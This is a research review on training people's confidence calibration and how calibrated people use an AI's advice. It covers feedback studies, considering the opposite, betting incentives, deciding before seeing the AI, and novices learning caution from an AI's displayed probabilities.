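Giving people feedback on their calibration or prompting them to think of reasons they might be wrong can bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. But much of the improvement seems to come from people becoming less confident overall, which doesn't help them find the judgments they got wrong. Most of the experiments on this used tasks other than fact-checking with AI, such as guessing people's incomes or classifying blood cells.

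### Feedback on answers and feedback on calibration

Psychologists call it outcome feedback when a trainer tells people after each judgment whether they were right. Calibration feedback covers many judgments at once, and might show someone that they were right only 70% of the time when they said they were 90% sure.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants 11 sessions, each with 200 probability assessments on general-knowledge questions followed by comprehensive feedback. Participants became much better calibrated, with almost all of the improvement coming after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

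Such fast learning suggests that people made a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported, without getting any better at spotting mistakes.

The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why.

Outcome feedback seems to help much less. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier experiments in which it failed to improve calibration. One likely reason is that a single outcome reveals very little. A person who says they are 80% sure and turns out to be wrong may be overconfident, or this may be one of the 20% of cases in which they should expect to be wrong.

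Calibration training often needs 100 or more trials per person before the feedback is informative, because chance can hide overconfidence in a small sample. Suppose someone always reports 80% confidence but has a 70% chance of being right each time. Over 20 judgments, the share they get right has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap they need to notice. It falls to about 5 points over 100 judgments and 3 points over 200. At the speeds Si and colleagues measured, checking 200 claims would take nearly three and a half hours with explanations and almost eight and a half with passages.

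In *Learning to Trust*, people learned from outcome feedback to correct an AI's stated confidence, but that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. People's own feeling of certainty is a much weaker signal, so they learn less about it from each outcome.

Recent studies of shorter training have had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2024), 153 business students made 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The study was exploratory, and this result comes from an analysis that matched similar participants.

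Matthew Martin and David Mandel (2025) found that neither of two kinds of feedback improved people's calibration. One group learned after each choice whether it was correct, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. Another group also received a score for each confidence rating and learned after each block whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, roughly the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were better calibrated throughout, but they didn't improve more than others.

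The 1980 general-knowledge questions are fairly similar to the claims that people check, but participants answered them from memory. Someone who learns to say 60% when working alone would need a different number when using an AI that is right 95% of the time. Because the earlier training transferred unevenly, training for AI-assisted fact-checking would probably have to use AI-assisted judgments.

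### Considering the opposite, betting and feedback

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three ways to calibrate people in a single session. They asked 241 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and to rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. Nobody had an AI's help in this comparison. Everyone made 10 practice predictions and then 20 more, under one of four conditions:

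- Considering the opposite: before rating their confidence, people named features of the profile that favoured the other answer, and the most likely reason they might be wrong.
- Betting: people staked up to 10 coins on each prediction, winning the stake if they were right and losing it if they were wrong.
- Calibration feedback: before the main task, people made 20 extra predictions. After each one they saw the correct answer and a label such as "over-confident". At the end they saw their accuracy, their average confidence and a chart comparing the two in five bands.
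- Control: people just made their predictions and rated their confidence.

| Method | Accuracy compared with control | Expected calibration error compared with control | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Higher | Lower | More mentally demanding and complex than any other condition |
| Betting | Higher | No significant difference | Experience no worse than control |
| Calibration feedback | Higher | Lower | Experience no worse than control, but an extra session |

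None of the methods significantly changed the share of predictions that people made with high confidence and got wrong, though this share trended lower when people considered the opposite or placed bets.

Calibration can improve without a clear drop in confident errors because calibration error also falls when accuracy rises. If someone stays 80% confident while their accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, their overconfidence halves. Ma and colleagues suggest that the methods made people think more carefully, which would explain the gain in accuracy.

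The feedback group had also practised on 20 extra profiles and seen the right answers, so its members may simply have learned more about who earns a high income. Another group that practised on the same profiles but saw only the answers would have shown how much the calibration feedback contributed.

People can't have learned much about their own calibration from the chart either. With 20 predictions spread evenly over five bands, even a perfectly calibrated person would show a calibration error of about 0.16 by chance. The labels were also misleading. If 80% counts as high confidence, a perfectly calibrated person who says 80% is labeled "over-confident" one time in five.

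Ma and colleagues suspect that betting failed because the coins were worth too little to motivate people. Ten coins came to five cents. The rules of the bet were also unsuited to the purpose. Someone who stakes b coins with a chance a of being right gains on average

b × a − b × (1 − a) = b(2a − 1)

This is positive whenever a is above 50%, so a person who wants as many coins as possible should stake all 10 on every prediction, whether they are 55% or 95% sure. Paying people by Brier score would have given them a reason to distinguish these cases.

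Considering the opposite has older support. Koriat and colleagues found in 1980 that writing down an opposing reason improved calibration. This may be harder with obscure claims. An income profile nearly always contains something that points the other way, but someone who has never heard of Joe Torre can't think of a reason he might not rank third in wins. An AI could supply the opposing reasons, as in a two-sided explanation, but the reader would have to judge whether they were any good.

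People may also not see that they need help with calibration. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than did people in the groups with feedback or opposing reasons.

### What calibrated people do with an AI's advice

Better calibration should help people decide when to accept advice. In a separate study with an AI and no training, Ma and colleagues found that people with worse calibration ended up wrong more often, both when the AI was right (correlation 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). But people who are bad at the task will tend to be overconfident and often wrong, so these correlations don't show that poor calibration caused the errors.

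The researchers then gave calibration feedback to 57 people and no training to another 60. Both groups predicted incomes, saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, and made a final decision. The AI was right 75% of the time.

The trained group was better calibrated and more accurate, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. When its members disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer given with higher confidence. They made fewer errors when the AI was right, but the groups did not differ significantly when it was wrong. Each person saw only about five wrong predictions in 20 profiles, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

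Ma and colleagues call the first result a reduction in under-reliance. But their measure counts any wrong final decision when the AI was right, so people who are better at the task on their own automatically score better. Accuracy on cases where people first disagreed with the AI is a stricter test, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. The trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing advice, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy.

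Some independent evidence supports the idea that overconfident people reject too much good advice. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people by Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on an AI.

Following the more confident party leads to errors when the AI's confidence is misleading. The trained group made more errors than the untrained group in cases where the AI was sure and wrong or unsure and right. If the profiles had the same mix as in the earlier study, seven of the 20 were such cases, and in six of those the AI was right but unsure. Most of the extra errors would then have come from people overruling the AI when it was right but unsure.

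Many lay users who check an unfamiliar claim have little knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answer. Recognising this would stop them from overruling the AI on a hunch, but they still wouldn't know where the AI was wrong.

### Who gains most from AI help

Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and colleagues studied the link between people's calibration and how much they benefit from AI, in an experiment Martin describes in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026). Online participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, with or without an AI's help. Less able participants gained more from the AI. Among equally able participants, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more.

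Suppose a person judges equal numbers of easy and hard cases. Working alone, they get 80% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, or 67.5% overall. An AI is right on 70% of each kind and reports 70% confidence in each answer. The person always goes with the more confident answer, whether it is their own or the AI's.

| Person's confidence on easy and hard cases | Whose answer they use | Accuracy |
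|---|---|---|
| 80% and 55% (calibrated) | Own on easy cases, AI's on hard ones | 75% |
| 95% and 85% (overconfident) | Always their own | 67.5% |
| 60% and 50% (underconfident) | Always the AI's | 70% |

Daniel Martin looked for the same pattern in existing data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Their accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a point more from AI (p = 0.026). This difference is as large as the average benefit, but both are small.

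The result is also fragile. It was no longer significant when he measured calibration by expected calibration error (p = 0.24), and it just missed significance when he gave every radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054). Only one of the three experimental designs in the data showed a significant association on its own.

Neither study trained anyone, so well-calibrated people may have gained more for other reasons, such as paying closer attention. The photographs and X-rays also gave people something to judge for themselves. Someone who knows nothing about a text claim is more like the person in the example who faced only hard cases and would do best by always accepting the AI's answer.

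### Deciding before seeing the AI

A simpler prompt makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos call this a cognitive forcing function, a step in an interface that pushes people to think before they accept advice. They reported in 2021 that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. Ma and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the steps make people think more carefully but also make the interface less pleasant to use.

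Reducing people's overreliance on AI doesn't necessarily make them less confident in their errors. They may defend a wrong answer against good advice once they have committed to it, or feel that they have a second opinion when the AI gives the same wrong answer. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, teams often kept a wrong answer when one of the AI agents agreed with it.

Several experiments on text claims have had people answer before getting help from AI. Danry and colleagues had people rate headlines before they saw the AI's feedback, and Rahman and colleagues had people judge COVID-19 claims before the debates. Because everyone in those experiments answered first, we can't tell from the results what difference it made. But answering first isn't enough to prevent confident errors, since some of Rahman and colleagues' participants stayed wrong and became more confident.

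### Learning caution from an AI

Hegeman and colleagues tested whether people could become better calibrated just by seeing an AI's predictions. Their 300 participants were novices who judged how likely it was that a white blood cell in a picture was cancerous. They studied 40 examples, then judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. Next, they judged another 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each. In the final test, they saw neither the right answers nor the AI's predictions.

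Each participant saw one of three versions of the same AI's predictions, which were right about 94% of the time. The first gave the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because the researchers had trained it on averaged human judgments. The second gave probabilities recalibrated to match the AI's accuracy, which were much more extreme. The third gave only the verdict.

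| What the AI showed | Calibration error at first | In the final test | Accuracy at first | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70.3% | 3.8 points |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 | About the same | 69.2% | 3.0 points |
| Verdict only | 0.067 | About the same | 67.3% | 2.6 points |

Calibration error, measured here as the reliability term of the Brier score, fell only for people who saw the cautious probabilities. On that group's average curve, a stated 90% corresponded to a real chance of roughly 68% at first and 77% in the final test. The terms of the group's Brier score add up to about 0.255 at first, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, and about 0.223 in the final test.

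The well-calibrated display failed to teach the novices because its certainty matched the AI's accuracy, which was much higher than theirs. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be about 94% sure on average, while a novice who is right 70% of the time should be about 70% sure. Almost half of the novices' probabilities were already at 10% or below or at 90% or above, so a display that also gave extreme probabilities gave them no reason to change. Seeing very certain probabilities is also nearly the same as being told the right answer, which the novices had already been told in 100 trials.

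People who saw the cautious display did not clearly learn which cells were hard. They became slightly better at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, but not significantly more so than the other groups. Hegeman and colleagues also converted each person's stated probabilities into the actual chances they corresponded to. This cancels out any uniform change in how sure a person sounds, so any remaining improvement would mean the person had learned to vary their confidence from cell to cell. That improvement was tiny and looked the same in all three groups. The researchers had not planned this analysis and judged it from a graph, but it agrees with their other results. People seem to have copied the AI's general level of caution, much as people's confidence moved towards the AI's in *As Confidence Aligns*.

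Lowering people's confidence across the board can remove overconfidence and still leave them unable to find their errors. Suppose someone reports 95% confidence in half of their judgments and gets 75% of those right, and reports 80% confidence in the other half and gets 65% right. After training, they report 75% and 65% instead, which is perfect calibration, but they still can't tell which judgments in each half are wrong.

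| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence on errors | 86% | 69% |
| Average confidence on right judgments | 88% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Confidence falls by 17 points on wrong judgments and by 18 points on right ones, and the AUC stays the same. The person now knows that about three in ten of their judgments are wrong, which may be reason enough to check more of them, but has no better idea which ones are wrong.

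The caution that suits people working alone can also be wrong for people working with an AI. Hegeman and colleagues tested people without the AI, but people checking claims usually have it in front of them. Hegeman's team cites 2022 work by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence, because they trusted it more. So the display people learn most from may not be the one that most helps them check the claim at hand.

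Showing people probabilities that are deliberately too cautious also raises a question of honesty. Hegeman and colleagues argue that the AI's real probabilities should stay available, and that designers should tell people when they have changed them for teaching. It is unclear whether people would still learn the lesson if they were told. It is also unclear how long the effect would last, because the final test came in the same session.

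Training may do more than raise or lower people's confidence overall. In 1988 Glen Sharp, Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod reported that performance feedback improved the resolution of people's confidence judgments, meaning how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Hegeman and colleagues suggest that an AI that responds to a learner's particular errors might teach what their passive display did not. Fact-checking lessons of this kind could use explanations with known mistakes, so that people practise looking for contradictions and sources that don't support the verdict.
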